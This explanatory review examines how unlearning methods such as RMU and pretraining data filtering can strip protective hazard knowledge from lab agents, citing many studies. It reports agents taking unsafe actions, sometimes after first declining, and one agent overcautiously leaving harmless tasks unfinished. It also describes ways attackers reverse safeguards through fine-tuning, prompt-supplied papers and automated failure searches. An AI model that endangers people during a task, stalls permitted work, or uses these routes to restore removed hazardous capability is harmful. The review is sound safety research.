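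About two-fifths of the unsafe actions came after a model had declined and the operator had insisted. Usually a simple reassurance was enough, such as that the fridge would be fine for a bottle of *Salmonella*. Claude Fable 5.2 had first declined in 116 of the 152 cases where it acted unsafely. Cases where a model first declined raise the share in which models flagged the hazard, since a model that declines has normally said why. Alt's counts imply that models had also flagged the hazard in at least half of the remaining cases.

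A model that shows no sign of noticing a hazard may still know about it. When asked in a chat about lighting a candle just below a cotton curtain, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused all ten times. In the simulator it lit the candle all ten times, and in the run that Alt quotes, its reasoning mentioned the lighter and the candle but not the curtain. It obviously knew that cotton burns, but it may have misjudged the distance in the camera image or attended only to the next command.

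Ignorance can explain very few of Alt's results. Across all single answers and plans, models acted unsafely without any sign of noticing the hazard in only 19 of 2,640 cases. The step-by-step figures are harder to interpret, partly because the GPT models return little of their reasoning.

Alt found that models acted more safely when there was a safe way to finish the job, and so did Shang and colleagues. In Alt's step-by-step tasks, a safe alternative cut unsafe actions from 40% to 25%. Among the leading models Shang and colleagues tested, the rate was 5–7% when a safe way existed. Some agents may have taken the safe route by luck, but the pattern suggests that many unsafe actions come from a strong tendency to complete the task, which removing knowledge would not directly change.

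### How much there is to lose

These results give some support to removal, since agents that mostly miss hazards they already know about might lose little by knowing less. An agent that acts safely in only 13% of risky cases has little safety to lose. Developers could gain more by training agents to act on what they know.

One weakness in this defence is that the tests mostly cover hazards that anyone working in a laboratory or a kitchen ought to know. Developers have no reason to remove the fact that bleach and acid make chlorine. They might remove more specialised knowledge about reactions or viruses, and none of these tests measures how often a model's safety depends on that knowledge.

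Models rarely fail these tests through ignorance, because they have learned the facts. The better agents become at using those facts, the more accidents removing them could cause. Suppose that removal cut the share of hazards an agent knows about from 98% to 70%. The 70% is invented, since nobody has measured the effect. If an agent's chances of knowing about a hazard, thinking of it and acting on it are independent, they multiply. An agent that thinks of and acts on 14% of the hazards it knows about would go from stopping in about 14% of cases to about 10%. An agent that does so for 95% of them would go from 93% to 67%.

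Some agents already do far better than the weak baseline in older studies. In Alt's simulator, GPT-6 Astra took no dangerous action in 100 runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol took one. But part of this safety seems to come from general caution. Across Alt's settings, GPT-6 Astra left about a quarter of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished, often because it stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. An agent that asks before pouring anything away doesn't need to know what is in the beaker, so it might stay fairly safe after losing some of its chemistry knowledge, but it would also interrupt people when there is no danger.

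## What unlearning takes away besides its target

Unlearning might cut the share of hazards an agent knows about from 98% to 70%, as in the invented example above, or barely change it. The size of the drop depends on collateral loss, which researchers have measured indirectly, by asking unlearned models about harmless subjects. Much of this work concerns RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published together with WMDP in 2024.

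### How RMU works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Later layers can use only the activations they receive, so RMU trains an early layer to pass on meaningless activations when the text is hazardous and its usual ones when the text is harmless.

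Training starts with two copies of the model, one of which stays frozen while the other changes. Both read passages from the forget set and the retain set. A formula called the loss measures how far the changing copy is from the desired behaviour, and training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The loss has two terms:

- Forget term: F = the average of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous passages
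- Retain term: R = the average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² over the tokens t of harmless passages
- Total loss: L = F + α·R

Here h(t) is the frozen copy's activations for token t at one chosen layer, and h′(t) is the changing copy's at the same layer. The vector u is a list of random numbers, scaled to length one, that Li and colleagues draw once and keep fixed throughout training. The number c sets the length of the target c·u, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The expression ‖…‖² is the squared length of the difference between two vectors, which is zero when they are identical.

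The forget term is smallest when every token in a hazardous passage produces the same activations, c·u, regardless of its meaning. Li and colleagues found that the size of these activations matters more than their direction, because later layers have difficulty processing unusually large ones. The retain term is smallest when the copy being trained produces the same activations on harmless text as the original. For Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. They applied the loss at layer 7 and updated only the weights in layers 5 to 7.

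The retain term protects only the kind of text it is trained on. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for the retain set but used Wikitext instead, because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Retain passages close to the target risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again. The biology forget set consisted of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and such papers contain a lot of ordinary biology. Nothing in the training therefore marked the boundary between hazardous and harmless virology.

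### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models that are now old. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
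| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The removal worked by the two usual tests. WMDP scores fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU scores fell by one or two points. Zephyr's accuracy on 122 more sensitive biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private, fell about as much as it had on WMDP. The three older methods they tried on Zephyr removed less hazardous knowledge and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

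The models did much worse on the subjects closest to the target. Two of the three dropped to about the level of guessing on virology, even though MMLU's virology questions are introductory. The overall score barely shows this, because a fall of 26 points in one of MMLU's 57 subjects lowers the average by less than half a point. Li and colleagues reported the problem themselves and wrote that RMU unlearns too much.

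The chemistry scores hardly changed, so the damage seems to have stayed mostly within the targeted fields. An agent built on one of these models would probably retain whatever knowledge it had of the dangers of old ether. A laboratory agent working with viruses would be more likely to miss a hazard because of the unlearning.

### Knowledge holes

The virology score showed damage where researchers already knew to look. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage elsewhere. They use "knowledge hole" to mean a clear, well-formed question that the original model answers well, the unlearned model answers badly, and the forget set doesn't answer. The last condition excludes questions that the model should fail after a successful removal.

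To find gaps in a model's knowledge near the target, Ko and colleagues had a language model pick out key terms from passages in the forget set and write a safe, general question about each term, which they call an adjacent question. A passage on making a pipe bomb, for instance, could lead to a question about the use of potassium nitrate in agriculture. For RMU, they generated 1,000 questions from 200 passages in its biology forget set. GPT-4o mini then discarded any that were invalid or that the forget passages could help answer, which left 105.

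Ko and colleagues found what they call latent questions through an automated search. One language model wrote questions, the unlearned model answered them, and a third model judged the result. The question-writing model received the highest reward, 10, when a valid question made the unlearned model produce gibberish. A bonus for variety discouraged it from repeating one successful question. Training on these rewards made it better at finding failures. The researchers kept only questions that had received the full 10, then removed invalid questions, overlaps with the forget set and near-duplicates. The search against RMU produced 1,627 questions, of which 75 remained after filtering.

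The study covers RMU and three other methods:

- LLMU trains the model to become worse at predicting harmful text, a technique known as gradient ascent. It also teaches irrelevant answers to harmful prompts and continues ordinary training on the retain set.
- GAKL also uses gradient ascent, but keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to those of the original.
- NPOGD treats the harmful answers as examples to avoid, much as developers do when they train a model on people's preferences, and continues ordinary training on the retain set.

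For these three methods, the forget set was 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons. The retain set was the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings before and after unlearning, and the share of answers rated 1 afterwards.

| Method | Adjacent questions | Latent questions | MMLU |
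|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 (38.5% rated 1) | 5.88 → 1.13 (89.4%) | 0.535 → 0.512 |
| GAKL | 7.26 → 2.26 (75.2%) | 6.10 → 1.13 (89.4%) | 0.535 → 0.516 |
| NPOGD | 7.26 → 3.66 (31.7%) | 6.22 → 1.19 (82.3%) | 0.535 → 0.536 |
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 (45.7%) | 7.75 → 1.04 (98.7%) | 0.585 → 0.574 |

RMU lowered the MMLU score by about one percentage point, but 48 of the 105 adjacent answers and 74 of the 75 latent answers received the lowest rating, which typically meant they were incomplete or gibberish. The results are not a fair ranking of the methods, because RMU had a different forget set and starting model from the others.

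The 98.7% was measured on the latent questions, which the model had already failed during the search, so a figure near 100% was to be expected. It shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but not how often an RMU model fails in ordinary use. A similar search would presumably find some weak spots in an untouched model too.

The adjacent questions are a fairer sample, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without using the unlearned model. But for RMU they asked for terms on the boundary between general biology and expert-level virology or bioweapons, so the 45.7% is probably higher than the model's failure rate on biology in general.

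On adjacent questions, the model treated with RMU also appears to have mostly either broken down or answered almost as well as before. Since 48 of its 105 answers were rated 1 and the overall average was 4.50, the other 57 must have averaged about 7.4, not far below the original 7.85. By the same arithmetic, the answers rated above 1 under LLMU averaged only about 5.

Several published failures concern protective knowledge. The RMU model produced nonsense when asked why a standard protocol for inactivating viruses matters. The GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The LLMU model wrote about the history of the word "India" when asked how to dispose of dangerous chemicals. The NPOGD model started a definition of a lethal dose but didn't finish it.

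Ko and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem and didn't score safety questions separately, so the examples don't show how much protective knowledge is lost. They do show that unlearning can remove protective knowledge that is of little use to an attacker. Each question also named its subject, which made it easier in that respect than recognizing a hazard. A model that can't explain how to dispose of dangerous chemicals when asked is unlikely to mention disposal unprompted.

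The damage also depends on how far a developer pushes the removal. After 600 training steps, the LLMU model still gave harmful answers to 2 of the forget set's 50 requests, and its rating on adjacent questions was 7.01, close to the original. By step 740, the harmful answers had gone and the rating had fallen to about 3.45. Nearly all the measured loss on adjacent questions occurred while the last two harmful answers were being removed. Stopping early might save much of the nearby knowledge, although the automated search still found many latent failures at step 600.

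### Attempts to repair the holes

Ko and colleagues tried to restore the LLMU model's lost answers by fine-tuning it on the questions they had found. Ordinary training raised the adjacent rating from 3.45 to 7.49, slightly above the original, but the model again gave harmful answers in 10% of cases. A variant that minimised the KL divergence, a statistical distance between outputs, raised the rating to 7.23 but brought back harmful answers in 90% of cases. New searches also found new gaps in both repaired models.

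Unlearned knowledge often returns after retraining, as Li and colleagues found when they fine-tuned an RMU model on its cybersecurity forget set. Harmful knowledge may return so easily because unlearning suppresses it without erasing it.

Ko and colleagues also added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again. They did this three times, each time with 600 latent questions from the latest search, 100 adjacent questions and 117 from TruthfulQA. The model gave no harmful answers after any round, but its adjacent rating went from 3.45 to 6.15, then 2.45, then 4.66. The 6.15 overstates the improvement, because 100 of the 161 adjacent questions were now part of the training. Even on the 600 latent questions added in the first round, the average rating rose only from 1.11 to 2.25. After each round, a fresh search found new questions on which the model failed almost completely.

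These repairs used one older method and a retain set of fewer than a thousand examples, so a developer with far more data might do better. Patching would still be a poor way to protect hazard recognition, because developers can only patch questions that someone has thought to ask, and the hazards that most need recognising are often ones nobody has listed.

### How the loss changes with distance

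In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) measured how far the damage spreads by testing models on subjects at increasing distances from the target. They identified the topic of each WMDP biology question and ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by how closely they matched it, using each article's rank as its distance from the topic. Language models then turned the articles into 352,961 multiple-choice questions on 70,706 topics. The ripple effect at a given distance is the average drop in accuracy on topics at that distance.

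The ten or so articles closest to influenza B virus cover other kinds of influenza. Avian influenza and viral pneumonia rank between about 10th and 50th, and rhinovirus, a common cause of colds, ranks between 50th and 100th. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250th and 500th. Articles beyond the 500th are mostly unrelated to the virus.

Rinberg and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All eight sharply lowered accuracy at distance 1. Accuracy generally recovered as distance increased, but some loss remained beyond distance 50. The two methods with the largest drops, GradDiff and TAR, reduced accuracy by more than 25% at distance 1 and also lowered it at every other distance. Methods that removed more near the target also tended to lower accuracy more at distances 50 and 500. None of the eight avoided this trade-off, which is some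 support for premise 4, the claim that removal can't spare the protective part.

However, Rinberg and colleagues also found that the unlearned models did much better on questions at distance 1 than on the WMDP questions themselves. They think current methods may suppress particular wordings without changing the model's knowledge of the underlying concept. If so, much protective knowledge may survive close to the target, but so may knowledge that an attacker could use, which would weaken both premise 4 and premise 1.

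The gap may also come partly from poor matches. The articles closest to "Agent Orange", the herbicide, include one on an album of the same name and one on the colour orange. The same rank can also reflect different degrees of relatedness in different fields. The article ranked 400th for influenza may still be closely related, while the one ranked 50th for a topic with little coverage may be off the subject. The curves therefore show that the loss fades with distance, but they don't identify a distance at which knowledge is safe.

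### Harmful and harmless uses of one subject

Distance from the target is a rough guide to protective knowledge, because a warning and a method of attack can concern the same thing. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) test this case more directly with 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and social engineering. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless use of one concept. The harmful examples form the forget set and the harmless ones form the retain set, so unlearning methods receive direct examples of what to keep, which Wikitext did not provide for RMU.

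Kale and Harris trained each model on both halves, then used four methods, including RMU, to remove the harmful half. Their main measure, contextual separation, is the model's helpfulness score on harmless questions minus its harmfulness score on harmful ones. A model scores badly on this measure if it answers everything or nothing.

The methods made the models reproduce less harmful text, but the models still separated harmful from harmless uses much less well than a model trained only on the harmless half. Gradient ascent on Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12, but it also reduced the overlap with the harmless ones from 0.70 to 0.09, below the 0.18 the model scored before any of this training. How well a model separated the two uses depended more on the concept and the model than on the method.

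This is stronger evidence for premise 4 than a drop in virology scores, because the retain set covered the concepts at stake. But the models had learned the harmful text shortly before unlearning, and they may store that knowledge differently from what they learned over months of pretraining.

The benefit of removal can be modest even where the collateral loss is large. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,000 harmful requests from six scientific fields and had another model judge whether the answers broke safety policies. In biology, RMU reduced the violation rate from 93.0% to 87.0% for Zephyr and from 79.2% to 57.2% for Mixtral. The rates in the other five fields changed little. Zephyr's rate in chemistry rose slightly, from 75.0% to 77.8%, which is unsurprising because Li and colleagues had not removed chemistry knowledge.

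The version of Zephyr that had lost its introductory virology knowledge still complied with most harmful biology requests. This suggests that a low WMDP score is weak evidence that a model has stopped responding to harmful requests. The result doesn't show that the model gave attackers useful help, since the judge counted any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer was only partly correct.

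Jiang and colleagues also looked at why models gave harmless answers. They asked five models whether they knew enough to answer harmless questions about the scientific terms in each request. If a model answered yes, the researchers attributed its harmless answer to safety training, and otherwise to ignorance. Ignorance accounted for only a small share of the harmless answers. The split is approximate because it relies on the models' own reports of what they know.

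If a model can't explain how to misuse a chemical because it has never heard of the chemical, it hasn't recognised any danger. It would have no particular reason to stop if a user asked it to heat the chemical for an innocent purpose, and this could cause an accident. Unlearning could therefore reduce both harmful answers and hazard recognition, and a test of misuse would detect only the drop in harmful answers.

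### When danger enters the agent's context

When RMU models fail to answer a question, they often produce blank lines or incoherent text. An informal research note from 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describes asking Zephyr to name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to the antiviral drug oseltamivir. The original model named one, while the RMU version wrote "The" followed by a long run of blank lines. Asked how a feature of ARM processors affects exploit development, the RMU version produced a jumble of words. Li and colleagues found that the unlearned Yi-34B was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps of an automated attack.

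The note attributes the gibberish to how RMU trains the model. On hazardous prompts, the activations change dramatically just after the layer where RMU applies its loss. A large random vector, which the note calls "junk", dominates the signal that later layers receive. When the researchers blocked this vector's direction, the model mostly wrote coherent sentences again.

The model now answered the influenza question fluently but wrongly, denying that any such mutation was known. For a doctor choosing a treatment, that could be worse than gibberish, which is at least an obvious failure. A less crude unlearning method might produce more errors of this kind.

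After unlearning, a question about removed knowledge can also disrupt a model's answer to a harmless question in the same prompt. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) combined questions about removed knowledge with unrelated questions about knowledge the model should have kept. The model's answers contained much less of the knowledge it should have kept than its answers to the harmless questions alone.

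Another test replaced wrong answer options in ordinary MMLU questions with terms common in the forget set. In one algebra question, for example, a wrong option became "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme. The correct answers stayed the same, but models treated with some unlearning methods answered these questions wrongly or at random. These methods had apparently tied the removal to keywords, so a keyword could disrupt answers even to unrelated questions.

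Hu and colleagues also point out that some questions don't belong clearly to either set. For example, whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines is a normal medical question about a toxin that could also serve as a weapon. A laboratory agent would encounter many such cases, because the materials it handles can be both useful and dangerous.

Together, these findings suggest that an unlearned agent could fail when it most needs to think about a hazard. An agent's context, the text it is working from, fills up with labels, protocols, search results and its own notes. If any of this resembles the forget set, an RMU model might become incoherent. This is an inference, since the experiments tested answers to questions and not agents carrying out tasks.

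Even a warning could set off the failure. Suppose a virology laboratory puts its biosafety manual into the agent's instructions to make up for lost knowledge. The manual names dangerous viruses and explains how they spread, so it may resemble the forget set more than anything else the agent reads, and it might disable the agent. The defence against premise 5, that something outside the model can make up for the loss, would then fail for this agent.

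A complete breakdown isn't always dangerous. If an agent writes blank lines instead of a command, the equipment may do nothing, and someone will probably notice. The same breakdown could cause an accident if the agent controls a process that needs constant attention, such as cooling a reaction. A partial failure may be harder to catch. The results on the algebra questions suggest that a model can keep answering in the right format but choose its answers badly, and an agent in that state might keep issuing commands that are valid but badly chosen.

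The problem might also be less common than the examples suggest. Zephyr complied with most of SoSBENCH's harmful biology requests even after RMU, so much dangerous material evidently doesn't trigger a collapse. More than half of the adjacent questions in Ko and colleagues' study also received a rating above the lowest. The gibberish comes from RMU's use of a random target, so other methods may fail differently or less often.

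None of these studies compared how often a model noticed an unmentioned hazard before and after unlearning. Researchers could start with the models that Li and colleagues have released, since the original versions are also public. Zephyr is too weak to run a laboratory, but researchers could give it a written procedure for handling a virus and ask whether it would carry out the next step. Half the procedures could contain a mistake that makes that step dangerous. Repeating the test with neutral labels in place of the virus names would help show whether the unlearned model had lost the knowledge or was breaking down at particular words.

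## What filtering the training data takes away

Data filtering removes documents before the model is trained, so what the model lacks depends on how the developer chose those documents. RMU instead trains a model to scramble hazardous text.

### Scores and thresholds

Pretraining datasets hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. Developers instead use a program called a classifier, which gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold and discards every document that scores above it. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter discards. Precision is the share of discarded documents that are hazardous. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

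Suppose a developer wants to remove instructions for making explosives, and a classifier gives five documents these invented scores:

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| Paper on preparing an explosive peroxide | 0.95 |
| Report on a flask of old ether that exploded | 0.80 |
| Safety manual chapter on solvents that form peroxides | 0.60 |
| Forum post with an explosives recipe, written in slang | 0.40 |
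| Recipe for bread | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the filter discards only the paper. To catch the forum post as well, the developer has to set the threshold below 0.4, which also discards the accident report and the safety manual. Recall rises from 50% to 100%, but precision falls from 100% to 50%.

The accident report scores high because it must include the compound's name, how it formed and what set it off, and the paper uses many of the same words. A better classifier would tell the two apart more often. But a report detailed enough to explain an explosion may also contain some of the information an attacker needs, so even a chemist would have trouble classifying a few documents.

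A model can still learn a warning after a filter removes most of the documents that mention it, but a rare warning may disappear entirely. Suppose the filter discards, at random, 80% of the texts that carry a particular warning. If 1,000 texts mention the danger of old ether, about 200 remain, which is probably plenty. If only five mention a rarer hazard, the chance that all five are discarded is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

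Developers also have a reason to set the threshold low. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes how researchers trained small models on English and Spanish stories while trying to keep them from learning Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly once even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter. Missing a small share of hazardous text may have a similar effect, although a language is a much broader subject than a weapon.

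The same paper compares a narrow filter with a broad one on Wikipedia. The narrow filter removed articles classified as biology, while the broad one also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Retraining the model on biology until it matched an unfiltered one took 85 million tokens after the narrow filter and 92 million after the broad one. On this measure, removing the three extra subjects, which presumably include first aid and toxicology, made the model about 8% more resistant to relearning biology.

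### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, of removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The researchers tried six kinds of classifier. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate but was too expensive to run over a whole training dataset, so they chose a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

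They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, although the difference is only 2.9 percentage points. They count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
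- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- Share that remains: 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67, so the filter removed about 33%

Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points, so the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The models also knew little to begin with. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, a score of 33.7% means it knows about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means about 8%. The experiment therefore can't show how much a filter would take from a model that knows most of the answers.

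Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing the models on all of MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions separately, and on prose, code and mathematics. None of these scores fell significantly at the threshold they chose, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. Filtering too aggressively mainly damaged performance in chemistry and biology, the subjects a laboratory agent needs most.

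Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers also shows how hard it is to predict what a filter will do. They tested the classifiers on documents Claude wrote in answer to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU and hazardous ones from WMDP. None of these documents resembled an accident report, so the test couldn't show how a classifier would treat one. The prompted Claude classifier did best. But when they combined it with the small classifier in a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data answered hazardous questions slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

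### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues published far more detail about their filter, which targeted biology. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as close to hazardous knowledge. They then discarded terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. In a random sample of 100, most are viruses, cell types and laboratory materials, but the sample also includes "virological surveillance" and "antimicrobial surfaces", which could easily appear in a text about preventing infections.

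Any document with two or more of these terms went to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples. The classifier processed long documents in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105, so it could reject a long safety manual over one passage it rated only 2% likely to be hazardous.

On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but it also flagged many harmless ones. Of the documents it flagged, 58% were hazardous when the test used only scientific papers, and 44% when it included web pages. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous. The proportion on the web is surely much smaller, so a smaller share of the documents flagged there would probably be hazardous.

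The blocklist flagged 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5 for another model, the blocklist and classifier together removed only 0.94% of the documents. The classifier therefore rated nearly nine in ten of the flagged documents as more likely harmless than hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a mixture richer in science and instructions. The "strong" filter removed everything the blocklist flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the web text, but used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final mixture.

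They found that WMDP's biology questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So they used two harder versions. One drops the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In the other, called cloze, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

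| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, harder questions | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

By Anthropic's formula, the weak filter cut the above-chance score by about 50% on the harder questions and 84% on the cloze version. One of the other scores rose, and the rest hardly fell.

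O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from WMDP's biology forget set. The filtered models recovered some of the knowledge but still scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, failed after a little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikitext also undid such safeguards, but the filtered models learned nothing hazardous from it.

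This is good evidence for premise 1, that removal reduces misuse, at least by attackers with little data. The evidence is weaker for well-prepared attackers. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing time. The attacker would also need a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

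### Giving the information back

An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, which shows they could still understand the facts when given them.

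This weakens premise 1, because an attacker can supply the right paper. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such an attacker could search for the information directly, so the model would add little. Their reply is more convincing for a model that only answers questions than for an agent that can turn a paper into a plan and carry it out.

Defenders of removal can use the same result against premise 5, the claim that nothing outside the model makes up for the lost knowledge. If a filtered model can use a virology abstract it has never seen, it can probably use a biosafety manual too. Unlike a model treated with RMU, it also hasn't been trained in a way that makes it break down when the manual names a virus, so filtering looks safer for agents in this respect.

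But the experiment was much easier than laboratory work. Each question named its subject and came with the passage that contained the answer. In their companion post, O'Brien and colleagues compare this to a search system that always finds the right text. An agent with a 200-page manual would have to recognise which page applied to its next step without being asked about it. In LabSafety Bench, strong models scored lower when researchers gave them passages retrieved from safety manuals. *Deep Ignorance* did not test whether a filtered model could use a manual to notice a hazard.

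O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with Circuit Breaking, because models with both safeguards did poorly even when they were given the abstract. But a model that can't use a paper about a dangerous virus might also be unable to use safety instructions about it. If so, stopping attackers from supplying the missing information would also stop the laboratory from supplying it.

### What the tests for side effects left out

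O'Brien and colleagues measured general knowledge with two selections from MMLU. One covers 53 of its 57 subjects, leaving out the four closest to the target. The other covers high-school and college biology. Neither includes virology or medical genetics, because they overlap too much with WMDP. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of unrelated knowledge, but RMU did some of its worst damage in virology, and a laboratory agent's protective knowledge would be most at risk there.

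Tests with better coverage of virology would still not measure hazard recognition. A biology exam might test whether the model knows what a centrifuge is for, but not whether it objects to a procedure in which someone opens the centrifuge immediately after a tube of infected cells has broken inside. To object, the model would have to know that the broken tube can fill the chamber with infectious droplets, and think of this unprompted. PIQA comes a little closer because it covers everyday physical actions, but handling infected cells isn't one of them.

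The models were also too weak to show some kinds of loss. The unfiltered one answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly, and none of the models had been trained to act as an assistant or an agent. They might well have missed the broken tube even without filtering.

In the companion post, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised how little the benchmarks changed after a filter removed about 10% of the data. They took this as a sign that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems fair for the knowledge these benchmarks cover, but it provides little evidence about rare hazards, which hardly affect such averages. In the paper itself, they are more cautious and acknowledge that removing so much data could change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect.

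Searching the discarded documents for safety texts would be a more direct check. O'Brien and colleagues read random samples from each source and concluded that their filters probably had high false-positive rates. They didn't count how many safety documents the filters had removed, or measure precision on the real training data, because labelling so much text would have been too difficult.

The 12 published examples of discarded documents include an article on the world's deadliest viruses, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics against resistant infections, a translation exercise that mentions early warnings of drought, a report on oil prices, and an entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The antibiotics entry is clearly protective knowledge, but 12 documents are far too few to estimate how much such knowledge the filter removed. None of them is a laboratory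 safety manual or an accident report.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the text their classifier had flagged and found that they matched the weapons information they wanted to remove. This suggests that their filter discarded less harmless text than the blocklist did. However, they don't report how much text they read or any separate search for safety documents, and they might have counted a safety text that describes a chemical weapon in detail as a correct match.

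O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtering code and models, so other researchers could fill this gap with fairly little effort. They could run a collection of safety manuals and accident reports through a similar filter and count how many it rejects. They could also compare how well the filtered and unfiltered models know the warnings in those documents, to see how much knowledge the filtering removed.

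### Filtering in 2026

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, and Maiwald and colleagues describe the technique as common in released models. Developers have disclosed much less about how they filter. When O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, they found no company that described its method, the amount of data it removed and the effect on its models.

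Filtering is also the usual safeguard in specialised biological models. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids the way ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects by 0.12 for viral proteins and had almost no effect for others. The separation was cleaner than for text, presumably because biologists had already labelled each protein with its source organism.

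Most of the lost performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and supplies many of the vectors used in gene therapy. An agent redesigning such a vector with the filtered model would be worse at predicting the effects of its changes, so it might miss a dangerous one. This is an inference, since the study measured predictions, not accidents. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance with about $80 or less of computing time, which would help a gene-therapy laboratory and an attacker equally.

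In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot gave an unusually clear account of filtering a frontier model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, but kept general coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it had probably learned something about hacking before the filtering began.

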